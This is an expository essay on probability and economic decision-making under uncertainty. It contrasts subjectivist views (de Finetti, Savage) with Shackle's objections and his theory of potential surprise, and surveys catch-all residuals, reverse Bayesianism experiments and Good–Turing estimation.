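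A family of distributions called Beta(*a*, *b*) makes the sums easy. A person who starts from Beta(*a*, *b*) and then sees *s* successes in *n* cases gives the next case a probability of

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

It is as if she had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures before the data came in. Two people who start far apart then move like this:

| Results so far | Starting from Beta(1, 1) | Starting from Beta(1, 9) |
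|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 success in 1 case | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 9 successes in 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 900 successes in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

After 1,000 cases it hardly matters where they began, though it would matter more if one of them had started with a firmer opinion. Someone who begins at Beta(10, 990) gives the first success a probability of 0.01, and gives that opinion as much weight as 1,000 observed cases. After she sees 900 successes in 1,000 cases, her probability for the next success is still only 0.46. Savage made the general point that, however much data two people agree in advance to collect, some pairs of starting opinions will still leave them far apart, even though neither opinion is extreme in any precise sense. Someone who begins by giving zero probability to a range of success rates can never be persuaded that the true rate lies in that range.

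Exchangeability is itself a judgment about the cases. If better wiring halves the rate of house fires, the order of the results does matter, because recent years are a better guide than old ones. Two insurers who ignore this may agree closely on an outdated rate.

### Knight's distinction as a matter of degree

Two insurers with different opinions about house fires will quote nearly the same rate once they have seen enough houses. But Shackle's firm builds this kind of plant perhaps once in twenty years. If the first plant pays off, directors who began with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 in the table move to 0.67 and 0.18. If the first five all pay off, which takes most of a century, they reach 0.86 and 0.40, and by then few people would regard the first plant and the fifth as exchangeable.

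So something like Knight's distinction reappears within the subjectivist view. Everyone has a probability for the factory as well as for the house, but data can constrain the probability for the house far more than the director's probability for the factory, which mostly reflects the opinion she started with. The amount of relevant data varies continuously, so no sharp line separates the two cases. This fits Knight's remark about "all gradations" better than it fits his insistence on a fundamental difference.

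According to Feduzi, Runde and Zappia's *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, de Finetti drew a similar conclusion. He took Knight's "risks" to be the cases where people's valuations differ only slightly, and thought they were insurable because of this agreement. Since agreement is a matter of degree, he declined to use Knight's terms.

De Finetti, who was associated with the insurer Assicurazioni Generali for more than thirty years, saw each insurance policy as a bet on a single event. If a house has an expected fire loss of £200 a year, its owner might pay up to £260 for insurance, and a wealthier insurer might accept anything above £220. Both would then gain from a premium of £240, and the bargain does not require a class of similar houses. De Finetti agreed that pooling helps, but he thought gains and losses would offset each other better across different hazards than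 across similar ones, because similar things are likely to suffer together. His view makes the Lloyd's underwriters who puzzled Knight seem much less odd.

An insurer can work out an expected loss from a subjective probability, but if experts disagree about that probability, the premium may still be more than anyone will pay. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a £100,000 loss at 0.001, another puts it at 0.003, and the insurer uses 0.002. If either expert is right, the insurer has the wrong rate, and a bigger pool will not cancel the error. Feduzi and colleagues point out that this gives the insurer a reason to charge more than the expected loss. They cite a survey of 78 French actuaries in which Cabantous again found higher premiums for ambiguous hazards. The actuaries were also warier of a pollution risk if one group of experts put it at 0.001 and another at 0.003 than if the experts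 agreed on a range between those figures.

### Small worlds

Savage's theorem applies to someone who can say what each act would lead to in each state. Savage compared this ideal to the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken literally, it would mean choosing a single detailed plan for the rest of one's life that accounts for every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He therefore confined the theory to *small worlds*, decision problems simplified enough to list every relevant state and consequence, such as the omelet problem. He could not formulate rules for choosing a small world, and believed that the choice might have to rest on judgment and experience.

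The simplification can distort the probabilities. In Savage's example, Jones is deciding whether to spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or to keep the money. The value of owning the convertible, a seemingly definite consequence, depends on whether he manages to arrange a long vacation somewhere warm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones thinks the vacation is as likely as not, and that the convertible is worth 3 units of utility to him with the vacation and 1 without it. A friend offers him a convertible if he correctly guesses whether the vacation will happen. Guessing "yes" has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and guessing "no" has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Someone who assumes the car is worth the same to him either way will infer from this 3-to-1 ratio that his probability for the vacation is 0.75, when it is actually 0.5. A director's bets on her own factory are misleading in a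 similar way, because she will need the winnings more if it fails.

Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still give the wrong probabilities in this way. This doesn't happen in an ordinary lottery, where the numbers drawn don't affect what the prize is worth. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he had no workable test for which small worlds give the right probabilities, and he called this "ground for caution".

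Later work removes part of the difficulty. According to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*, a theorem by Joyce makes an option's expected utility the same however one divides up the states. A director can then get the same answer from a short list, such as "pays off" and "does not pay off", as from a long one. To do so, she must still put a value on "does not pay off", which is the hard part.

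Savage's claim is thus narrower than Friedman's, which covers "every conceivable event". Savage holds that a person who has already simplified her problem should have probabilities within it, and he leaves the simplifying to her.

### Can a sensible person refuse to bet?

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reject the idea that rational people must have betting odds for everything. Kay argues that sensible people decline most bets and answer "I don't know". He and King don't know or care which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, so they don't bet on it, and no bookmaker can profit from their ignorance. Anyone who offers them a bet probably knows more than they do. Kay also finds it strange to base a theory of rational behaviour on gambling, when many people in betting shops are addicted or deluded.

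Part of this dispute is about what "probability" means. Kay says it is meaningless to give a probability of 0.7 that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is or it isn't. But Savage's eggs are also already good or rotten when the man bets on them, and a subjectivist's probability describes the man's beliefs about them. Kay also says it makes no sense to ask for the probability that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. A subjectivist would have given a tiny probability for that city and month, and a much larger one for a pandemic somewhere within a few decades. Kay and King had written that we must expect an epidemic from a virus that does not yet exist, which suggests they would rather have bet on one than against it.

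The refusal to bet is a stronger objection, at least to the Dutch book argument. Suppose a man will pay at most £0.40 for either the rain ticket or the no-rain ticket, and will sell neither for less than £0.60. If he buys both, he pays at most £0.80 and gets £1 back. If he sells both, he receives at least £1.20 and pays out £1. No bookmaker can guarantee that he loses money with these tickets, even though he has no single probability of rain. Feduzi and colleagues report that de Finetti and Savage accepted in a joint paper of 1962 that people may have such a "non-betting zone", for example in fields where they feel incompetent.

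A better reply from subjectivists is that people cannot decline every choice. Ramsey observed that whenever we go to the station we are betting that a train will run. Shackle's firm must either build the plant or not. Suppose the plant costs £10 million and brings in £25 million if it works and nothing if it fails. A firm that cares only about expected money should build if the probability of success is above 0.40, since 0.40 × £25 million = £10 million. If the firm turns the project down, it has acted as though the probability were lower than that, even if its directors say they have no idea.

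This reply also avoids most of Kay's worry about better-informed opponents, since the plant is not trying to cheat anyone. In Savage's test with the eggs, the man chooses which egg to back and can't lose money, so he has no reason to refuse. Kay's warning is still good advice in financial markets, but a subjectivist can follow it by treating the offer of a bet as evidence about what the other person knows.

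However, the firm's decision shows only whether its probability is above or below 0.40. If it would build for a return of £25 million but not for £15 million, its probability lies somewhere between 0.40 and 0.67. To get a single number, we would have to know what it would do at every return in between, most of which it will never be offered. Savage's completeness postulate assumes that it has a settled preference in each case. We would also need to know what the firm values. If it refuses every project that could bankrupt it, however likely the project is to succeed, we can infer very little about its beliefs from a refusal.

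Savage suggested testing whether someone is indifferent between two options by adding a very small bonus to one of them and seeing whether that settles the choice. Suppose a director is torn between two possible plants, and someone adds £1 to the expected profit of the first. If she is still torn, she was not indifferent, and may be unable to compare them. She will have to choose in the end, but her choice need not express a preference she already had. Savage might answer that she should think longer until she has one. That is reasonable advice for a question she can investigate, but with a new kind of plant she may run out of things to learn before she can compare the two.

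LeRoy and Singell wrote that to deny subjective probabilities is to deny that people can choose consistently among lotteries, and Kay replies that he and King do deny this. The disagreement is mainly about completeness, and about whether a person who must make one choice ought to have consistent answers ready for thousands of others. It is also about how closely the choice resembles a lottery. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and says the comparison is sometimes convincing and sometimes not. It is convincing for an insurer with a million houses, but for the firm with one new plant, it requires the directors to supply both the odds and the list of prizes themselves.

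## Shackle's case against probability, and the replies

Subjectivists ask the directors of a firm with one new plant to supply both the odds and the list of outcomes. Shackle thought they could supply neither in the form that probability requires. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, finds two objections in Shackle's work as early as 1949. One is that the firm will make the decision only once, so a frequency is irrelevant to it. The other is that the directors can never know that their list is complete, so they cannot justify giving the listed outcomes probabilities that add up to 1.

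Either objection can apply without the other. Someone with a ticket for a single lottery draw will never see that draw repeated, but she can list every prize. A life insurer sells the same contract millions of times and may have to pay for deaths from a disease that nobody listed.

### Decisions that can be taken only once

Shackle calls a long series of throws of a die, taken as a whole, a *divisible experiment*, and a single throw a *non-divisible* one. In 6,000 throws of a fair die, the number of sixes will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, and if there were 2,000, we would conclude that something was wrong with the die. A six on one throw gives us no reason to conclude anything. Shackle therefore says that probability is knowledge about the series. He compares a probability applied to a single throw to a racing tipster's choice of horse, which can lose without upsetting anybody's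 system of knowledge.

An insurer makes a householder's non-divisible experiment part of a divisible one by pooling it with thousands of others. Shackle elsewhere called decisions that don't belong to any such series "non-seriable". Building the new plant is an example, and it is also what he calls a *crucial experiment*, one that destroys the conditions in which the firm undertook it. Once the plant is running, rivals can see whether the new technique works and copy it. The plant may start the firm on a vast expansion or ruin it, and either way the firm can't return to where it was and try again. Shackle says the same of battles, elections and negotiations.

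Shackle's later books extend this to the whole economy, which he compared to a kaleidoscope. Derbyshire (2026) explains the idea in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*. When a firm launches a new product, its competitors respond, and those responses provoke others. The launch removes some of the possibilities the firm had considered, creates new ones and alters the rest.

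Shackle foresaw the obvious objection that no two throws of a die are exactly alike either, since identical throws would presumably give the same result. An objector could then ask why, if we can pool throws that differ a little, we can't pool investments that differ somewhat more. He conceded that this might have force for the largest firms, those with many products and markets and perhaps £1,000 million of assets in 1970. He also noted that an experiment can be crucial for one firm but not for a large collection of firms. His case against probability therefore applies to decisions that are large for the person or firm taking them, not to business decisions in general.

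### What a frequency means to someone who acts once

Suppose a woman needs an operation that she will have only once. One surgeon loses 1 patient in 1,000, and another, with similar patients, loses 1 in 10. She would be foolish to ignore these figures, even though she will either live or die and has no repeated operations over which her results could average out.

Shackle comes close to admitting this. He says that it may be silly to back an outsider against the expert's choice of horse, and sillier still to bet heavily on the expert's choice if one can't afford to lose. He thereby grants that odds can guide a single bet, and a subjectivist can accept his warning about ruin. A firm that cared only about expected money would build the last section's £10 million plant if its chance of success was above 0.40. But if failure would bankrupt the firm, its directors might give bankruptcy a utility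 of 0, carrying on as before a utility of 1, and success a utility of 1.2. They should then build only if the chance of success is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so they can use a probability and still be very reluctant to risk the firm.

However, the woman has records of similar patients, while the firm has no records of similar plants. Shackle conflates this lack of records with the problem of acting only once. The lack of records is a serious problem, but it is Knight's problem about grouping. Acting only once does not by itself make a good frequency useless.

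Shackle's contemporaries argued about this for a decade. In a 1950 letter that Zappia quotes, the economist William Baumol, then on Shackle's side, wrote to him about a colleague who wanted people to maximise expected utility even in decisions they would never repeat. "Will the irrelevance of probability features for such decisions never be understood?" he asked. The economist Kenneth Arrow surveyed theories of decision in 1951 and judged Shackle's the only formal theory without probabilities worth examining, but he rejected it. According to Zappia (2008), in *Non-Bayesian decision theory ante-litteram*, Arrow defended probability by denying that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty made any difference to behaviour. Knight had said much the same about a truly isolated choice.

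Shackle defended his views at conferences in Paris in 1952 and Pittsburgh in 1955, but interest in them had faded by the early 1960s. Zappia (2014), in *Non-Bayesian decision theory ahead of its time*, partly blames Shackle, who would not see that his critics were influenced by the new subjective reading of probability. His objections to frequencies had little force against people who used probability to mean degrees of belief. He also failed to work with the critics who liked his theory. Zappia and Basili (2005), in *Shackle versus Savage*, add that he did not develop some useful suggestions from Arrow and others.

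One can also reject the frequency interpretation of probability without becoming a subjectivist. John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* appeared in the same year as Knight's book, took a probability to be how strongly a body of evidence justifies believing a conclusion. That conclusion can be "This plant will pay", even if there is only ever one plant. But as Zappia points out, Keynes thought that many of these probabilities have no numerical value, and that some cannot even be ranked against each other. Under his theory, the directors can therefore speak of the probability of success, but they may not have a number with which to calculate an expected value.

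### One-shot choices and missing possibilities

Langlois (1982), in *Subjective Probability and Subjective Economics*, argues that economists in the tradition of Knight, Shackle and Ludwig von Mises have confused uncertainty about which of several known outcomes will happen with ignorance of what the outcomes are. He thinks probability deals perfectly well with the uncertainty, even for a choice made only once, and that these economists really care about the ignorance.

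He takes an example from Mises in which seven out of ten people with a disease survive. A doctor examines one patient, finds him young and strong, and raises the estimate of his chance of survival to 90%. Although the patient will have the disease only once, the 70% survival rate was a sensible starting point, and the examination gave the doctor a better estimate.

Langlois gives his own example, in which a red or a green light has already flashed in a sealed room and nobody knows how the lights work. You win $100 if it was green and lose $100 if it was red. Langlois thinks you shouldn't pay to exchange this for a bet on a coin that you have watched land fairly several million times, because you have no more reason to expect red than green. He allows that people might in fact pay. His view is reasonable for a single bet, but the example works because he has told you that there are exactly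 two lights and what each one pays.

A trader in pork futures is in a similar position. The price in three months may be unpredictable, and no insurer will cover the trader's losses, but everybody knows the terms of the contract and that the price will be some number of dollars. Langlois contrasts this with an investor who notices that a business could develop in a way she had never considered. She has added an outcome to her list, which she had to do before she could give it a probability.

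The charge of confusion is not entirely fair to Shackle's position in *Expectation, Enterprise and Profit* (1970). There he calls the crucial experiment "one source" of the trouble with probability, and then asks separately whether one might still use probability to express judgments. He wonders what a director would mean by saying 0.6, perhaps that 60% of plants would succeed if the firm could build the same plant again and again. A subjectivist would point to Savage's test, which gets the number from her choices between bets. Shackle doesn't discuss that answer, but he doesn't need to refute it, because he objects to the distributional character of subjective probability. He says it is "not the subjectiveness of subjective probability that we find unsatisfactory", and his own measure, potential surprise, is subjective too.

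### A list that nobody can finish

Shackle calls probability "distributional" because it divides a fixed total among the possible outcomes. Suppose a director gives 0.60 to "the plant pays", 0.25 to "demand is too weak" and 0.15 to "a rival copies the process". An engineer then suggests that the process may corrode the machines. To give this a probability of 0.10, the director must take 0.10 from the other outcomes, even though she has learned nothing new about demand or rivals.

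She could reply that learning of a new way to fail should make her less confident of success. That is true, but it means her 0.60 was too high before the engineer spoke, only because she hadn't thought of corrosion. If she expects to hear of more such hazards, her 0.54 or so is probably too high as well. Shackle's objection is that she has no reason to treat the list as complete on any particular day. He wanted a measure in which her judgment of one outcome does not depend on her judgments of its rivals, so that adding new outcomes would not change her judgments of the old ones.

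Shackle also offered mathematicians a more "esoteric" version. If each possible future is a function of time, there are more possible futures than real numbers, and he asked how real numbers could then serve as their probabilities. The argument fails because different futures can share a probability, and because we can give probabilities to groups of futures without giving a positive one to each. We do this whenever we say that a man is probably between 170 and 180 cm tall, though that range contains infinitely many exact heights. Mathematicians also routinely define probabilities over whole paths through time, such as the path of a drifting particle.

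The simpler point about unfinished lists is harder to dismiss, as we can see by returning to the urn. A man is certain that it holds only red and black balls. The usual way to revise a probability is *Bayes's rule*, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Let H be "the urn contains yellow balls". The man's P(H) is 0, so the top of the fraction is 0 whatever the evidence. If a friend tells him she saw a yellow ball go in, he must conclude that she is lying or mistaken. If he then draws a yellow ball himself, P(E) is also 0, so the formula becomes 0/0 and he cannot use it to revise his belief.

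People who revise their probabilities by this rule are called Bayesians, and they usually advise against giving a probability of exactly 0 to anything that could happen. A man can follow this advice only for outcomes he has thought of. If yellow never occurred to him, he has not judged it impossible, but he cannot give it a probability by name. Feduzi and Runde, in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, conclude that classical Bayesian methods are poorly suited to such cases, and examine how managers can extend the list of possible states.

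### A share for "anything else"

The most common reply is to reserve some probability for outcomes that nobody has thought of. According to Derbyshire, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick addressed this problem in 1981, in the first full paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They imagined a critic who objects that the real list of scenarios is infinite, so any analysis leaves out scenarios that nobody has considered. They proposed a catch-all category for them. This is Shackle's residual hypothesis, which he described as "an empty box of unknown contents".

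Langlois also accepts such "black box" outcomes as the best one can do for the moment. He reasons that the firm must use some list to decide consciously, and that every list is an approximation.

With a box, the director could begin with 0.54 for success, 0.225 for weak demand, 0.135 for a rival and 0.10 in the box for anything else. When the engineer mentions corrosion, she can take 0.04 out of the box and leave her other figures unchanged. But if her colleagues then think of five more hazards that each deserve 0.02, a total of 0.10, the box will have only 0.06 left, and she will have to cut the probabilities of the outcomes on her original list.

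This is likely to happen if people make the box too small, a tendency known as *catch-all underestimation bias*. Derbyshire worries that an analyst who has to make room for new scenarios may give dangerous ones low probabilities, and that policymakers will then neglect them. Derbyshire also reports that Shackle, in a 1961 book, called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that a residual could solve the problem by itself, because nobody can know what probability to give it.

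The box causes another difficulty when evidence comes in. Suppose the director gives 0.60 to strong demand, 0.30 to weak demand and 0.10 to anything else. Early sales are poor, which she thought had a probability of 0.2 if demand was strong and 0.8 if it was weak. To use Bayes's rule she also needs the probability of poor sales given "anything else", and she can hardly work that out for something she has not imagined. If it is 0, her probability of strong demand falls to 0.33 and that of the box falls to 0. If it is 1, strong demand falls to 0.26 and the box rises to 0.22. In both cases, however, weak demand is now exactly twice as probable as strong demand, so she can compare the outcomes she has thought of without knowing what is in the box.

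So a residual works fairly well for choosing between two plants that face much the same unknown hazards. It helps less in deciding whether to build a plant at all, because that depends on how much probability the residual should have and how bad the outcomes it covers might be.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule for what to do once somebody discovers a new outcome. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, explain the rule and test it. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out, while here the list grows, which is where the name *reverse Bayesianism* comes from. If *s* and *t* are two states that a person already knew about, and P₀ and P₁ are her probabilities before and after the discovery, then

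P₀(*s*) / P₀(*t*) = P₁(*s*) / P₁(*t*).

In other words, the new outcome takes probability from the old ones in proportion to what they had. The director without a box can apply the rule like this:

| Outcome | Before | If corrosion gets 0.10 | If corrosion gets 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant pays | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Demand is too weak | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| A rival copies the process | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.09 |
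| The machines corrode | not listed | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Success is still four times as probable as a rival copying the process. The rule permits both of the right-hand columns, so the director has to judge separately how probable corrosion is.

A later version of the theory also allows for undiscovered outcomes. Becker and colleagues illustrate it with a student choosing between two graduate schools, each of which might lead to a job at a research university or at a teaching college. A state specifies what each school would lead to, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Adding "something else" as a third result makes 3 × 3 = 9. The student can then include the unknown in her list without being able to describe it. If she learns that graduates also find jobs in the private sector, there are 9 states she can fully describe, and 16 with a new "something else". Her probability for the unknown may fall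 because there is one fewer thing to discover, or rise because the discovery convinces her that there is more she hasn't thought of.

The rule makes sense if the discovery gives no information about the relative chances of the old outcomes. Adding red balls to an urn of black and white ones, for example, does not change the ratio of black to white. A business discovery often does change such ratios. If the engineer had warned that the process gives off a gas that the government may ban, the director should also expect fewer rivals to copy it, so the probability of "a rival copies the process" should fall by more than the rule requires. Shackle's crucial experiments are also likely to break the rule, because they change the old possibilities while creating new ones.

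### How people respond to a new outcome

Becker and colleagues tested in two experiments whether people follow the rule. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn in which 24 balls carried a prize of 80 tokens and 36 a prize of 190. Without knowing these numbers, they estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. The experimenters then produced a second urn, showed that it contained a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and poured its 15 balls into the first. The participants then made their estimates again. The experimenters had told some of them at the start that the urn contained "two and only two prizes", and others that new prizes might be added at any point.

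After the surprise, people reduced their estimates for the old prizes by an average of 7.5 to 10 percentage points for the 80-token prize and 11 to 14 for the 190-token prize. The correct reductions were 8 and 12, so the participants did well given that they did not know how many balls had gone in. The ratio between the two estimates did not change significantly in three of the four groups. In the fourth, more people raised it than lowered it, but the average change was close to zero. Only about a fifth of participants kept the ratio exactly constant, so the rule describes the average better than individuals.

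These results support reverse Bayesianism in a situation where it is clearly correct, because the old balls stayed in the urn. They don't show whether people keep the ratios when they should not.

Participants in the experiment could also leave a residual for prizes they had not seen, because their estimates for the prizes they had seen did not have to add up to 100%. Of the 193 people warned that new prizes might be added, only 6 left a residual before the surprise, and 27 did afterwards. Before the surprise, however, the warned participants asked about 25% more than the others to sell a draw. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope about the unknown, but they caution that asking for selling prices tends to produce high valuations of uncertain prospects.

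In the second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, which each held 100 marbles in two to four colours. The plan was to test 300 people, but the pandemic prevented this. After every draw, participants estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen, and how many were of colours they had not yet seen. Again, the ratios between known colours showed no significant change when a new colour appeared, after correction for the number of tests. This may be partly because the software had a button for repeating the previous estimate, and many people did not change their estimates at all.

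This time, people's estimates for unseen colours started high and fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of participants still expected another colour after 30 draws. The two experiments differ in several ways, so we can't be sure why the results are so different. One likely reason is that the second asked about unseen colours directly, whereas the first asked only about prizes people had already seen. If so, an analyst who wants a realistic residual should ask people for it explicitly instead of relying on them to leave some probability unassigned.

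### Trees that gain branches

Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, finds a master list that includes "something else" unsatisfactory. He wants to allow for a person who knows that her picture of a decision will change but can't describe the changes in advance. He credits Shackle as one of his inspirations.

A *decision tree* is a diagram with a branch for each choice and each possible event. Hammond calls a tree "enlivened" when it gains branches. In his example, Odysseus starts with a simple picture of his voyage home. The sorceress Circe tells him about the Sirens, which adds a branch in which he and his crew die on their island. She then tells him how he could hear their song and escape, which adds another.

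To plan for such changes, Hammond inserts an extra point into the tree wherever it might gain branches. The decision-maker gives a probability η to the event that it does. Let *v* be the expected utility of continuing if the tree stays as it is, and *w* her estimate of the expected utility if new branches appear. The value at that point is then

(1 − η)*v* + η*w*.

She cannot calculate *w* from the new branches because she doesn't know what they are. Hammond compares *w* to the score a chess program gives a position. The program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it stops after a number of moves and estimates how good the resulting position is.

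For simplicity, this example uses money instead of utility. Suppose the new plant is worth £4 million if nothing unforeseen happens, and the directors put the chance of something unforeseen at 0.2. If they think an unforeseen event would leave the firm £6 million worse off, the plant's expected value is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = £2 million, and they should build it. If they expect a £30 million loss instead, the expected value is −£2.8 million, and they should not. The expected value is zero at a loss of £16 million. The directors may find it easier to say whether an unforeseen event would cost more or less than £16 million than to give an exact figure.

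Hammond proves that a person can consistently maximise expected utility in trees of this kind. In his framework, reverse Bayesianism follows from conditioning. If we take the probabilities in the larger tree and suppose that no new branches appear, we recover the probabilities in the original one. He admits that full rationality requires good reasons for the estimates as well as consistency. Unlike a chess program, which can improve its scores by playing huge numbers of games under fixed rules, the directors can't play out the next twenty years of their industry even once before they decide. Hammond's advice to revise the tree before each new decision is sensible, but it helps less with a plant that uses up most of the firm's money at the start.

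### Estimating the chance of something new

Shackle and Derbyshire say that nobody can know how much probability to give the residual. Statisticians have a good way to estimate it for some problems. Suppose we draw 100 balls from an urn, replacing each one, and 5 colours each turn up exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the British mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next ball will be a new colour at about 5/100, or 5%.

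We can see why by picking one of the 100 draws at random and pretending that it came last. It would have brought a new colour only if its colour appears nowhere else in the record, and this is true of 5 draws out of 100. If the order of the draws carries no information, the real last draw was no different from the others. The same result follows from algebra. If colour *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the balls, then after *n* draws

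expected number of colours seen exactly once = Σ *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that draw *n* is a colour not seen in the first *n* − 1 draws. For *n* = 100, the chance that the next draw is a new colour is only slightly lower.

The formula doesn't require a list of colours or a guess at how many there are. It is only approximate, since the count of 5 could easily have been 3 or 8 by chance. It also gives no information about which colour will come next or what it will be worth.

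The estimate holds only if the balls keep coming from the same urn in the same way or, in de Finetti's terms, if the draws are exchangeable. If someone adds yellow balls after the hundredth draw, the 5% figure is no longer reliable. A crucial experiment poses a greater problem, because the draw itself changes the urn. The formula is also useless with a single case. After a firm has built its first plant, it has seen one result exactly once, so the formula gives 1/1, which implies that the next plant is certain to turn out in an entirely new way.

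The firm may still have a longer record of its own plans. Suppose it looks back over 40 projects of all kinds and finds that 12 ran into serious trouble that was not on the original list of risks. It could then start with a probability of 0.30 for "anything else" in the next plan. This applies Knight's idea of pooling a man's judgments to what those judgments left out. It assumes that the firm is about as good at foreseeing trouble in a new technology as it was in its old business, which is probably too generous. Even so, 12 out of 40 is better evidence than a director's feeling that the list is complete.

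## Shackle's alternative: potential surprise

A director who reserves a probability of 0.30 for "anything else" has only 0.70 left to divide among the outcomes she has thought of. Shackle wanted a measure that she would not have to divide. He suggested that she ask, for each outcome, how surprised she would be if it happened, which is the outcome's *potential surprise*. Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, report that Shackle had the germ of the idea in the summer of 1937 and later said the key insight came to him at the kitchen sink. He developed it in a series of articles before publishing *Expectation in Economics* in 1949.

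### A scale of disbelief

Potential surprise runs from zero to a maximum, set at 10 in the examples here. The director gives 0 to an outcome she considers perfectly possible and 10 to one she rejects as impossible. For values in between, Shackle suggests using memories as benchmarks. The director may remember how hard it once was to believe that a certain rival would go bankrupt, whether or not it did, and judge that a failure of her new machines would be about as hard to believe.

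Kwak explains in *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory* that giving an outcome zero surprise means only that the person knows of nothing to prevent it, not that they expect it. Several rival outcomes can therefore have zero surprise at once. The director can find three rivals perfectly possible, though she could not give each a probability of 1/2. When the engineer warns her about corrosion, she can give it a surprise of 4 without changing her other figures.

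The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen complained in 1958 that the theory lacked clear axioms. Donald Katzner later supplied some, which Kwak restates in *A functional representation of potential surprise ordering*. On a scale of 0 to 10, every outcome gets a number *s* in that range, and for any two outcomes A and B,

s(A or B) = min{s(A), s(B)}.

In addition, at least one outcome on any complete list of rivals must have a surprise of 0.

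Under the formula, an outcome is only as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen. Suppose the firm could lose £200,000 through a strike, with a surprise of 6, or through a price war, with a surprise of 4. The loss then has a surprise of 4, because the director should not find it more surprising than a price war that would cause it.

The rule about complete lists seems reasonable because something has to happen, and it would be odd to disbelieve every possibility. (The director can complete her list with a residual hypothesis.) But *Belief and Surprise* (Hsia 2013) gives a possible counterexample. Someone who knows that Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican may be slightly surprised to hear that he was not a pacifist, given his religion, and also slightly surprised to hear that he was one, given his party. Shackle's rule doesn't allow both to be surprising. One could reply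 that conflicting evidence should leave a person with no expectation either way, but that is advice about how to react, and people may not follow it.

### From surprise to attention

Shackle next draws a curve showing how much each gain or loss from a project would surprise the director. He expects it to look like a cross-section of a flat-bottomed basin. The bottom covers the results she finds perfectly possible, usually some gains and some losses. Beyond it, larger gains and losses are harder to believe, until surprise reaches its maximum and she rejects them altogether. The two sides need not be equally steep.

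A huge gain is interesting but hard to believe, while a small one is easy to believe but dull. Shackle calls an outcome's power to hold the decision-maker's attention its *ascendancy*. If *x* is the gain or loss and *y* its surprise, ascendancy A(*x*, *y*) must meet these conditions:

- It rises with the size of the gain or loss.
- It falls as surprise rises.
- It is zero when surprise is at its maximum.

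Shackle doesn't give a particular formula, but a simple one that meets the conditions is

A = |*x*|(1 − *y*/10),

where |*x*| is the size of the gain or loss without its sign. Here it is for an invented plant:

| Outcome (£ thousand) | Surprise | Ascendancy |
|---|---|---|
| +600 | 9 | 60 |
| +300 | 5 | 150 |
| +100 | 0 | 100 |
| −50 | 0 | 50 |
| −200 | 4 | 120 |
| −500 | 9 | 50 |

The gain with the highest ascendancy is the *focus gain*, and the loss with the highest ascendancy is the *focus loss*. For this plant, they are +300 and −200. In Shackle's theory, the director judges the plant by these two outcomes alone.

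Suppose the engineer then points out that the plant could explode and cost the firm £2 million. The director finds this very hard to believe and gives it a surprise of 9. The explosion's ascendancy is 2,000 × 0.1 = 200, so it replaces −200 as the focus loss. The surprise of every other outcome has not changed, but the director will now see the plant quite differently.

### Choosing between projects

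The director cannot yet compare one plant's gain of 300 at surprise 5 with another plant's gain of 250 at surprise 2. To make them comparable, Shackle replaces each focus outcome with a perfectly possible one, at surprise 0, that has the same ascendancy. A gain of 300 at surprise 5 has an ascendancy of 150, as does a gain of 150 at surprise 0. The first plant's *standardized* focus gain is therefore 150. Its standardized focus loss was 120 before anybody mentioned the explosion.

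Suppose a warehouse has a standardized focus gain of 90 and a standardized focus loss of 40. Compared with the warehouse, the plant offers 60 more gain but 80 more loss. A director who wants at least £1 of extra gain for each extra £1 of loss will choose the warehouse, and one who is content with 50p will choose the plant. Shackle thinks people require more and more gain for each further step of loss. He calls investors "cautious" if no gain could persuade them to risk everything they have available to invest, and "audacious" if a big enough gain could.

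He uses this to explain how large a plant a firm will build. If a plant twice the size offers twice the focus gain and twice the focus loss, the firm will expand until the extra gain no longer makes up for the extra loss. It may expand further if it can borrow against the new plant alone, because the lender then bears part of the loss if the plant fails.

Shackle also describes a cruder method. The director decides how surprising a loss must be before she can ignore it, and how large a loss the firm can tolerate. She rejects any project that could lose more than this, unless the loss would be surprising enough to ignore. Of the remaining projects, she picks the one with the largest gain. Earl (2018), in *G. L. S. Shackle's introspective behavioral economics*, finds elements of Herbert Simon's *satisficing* in Shackle's theory. Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough without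 looking for the best.

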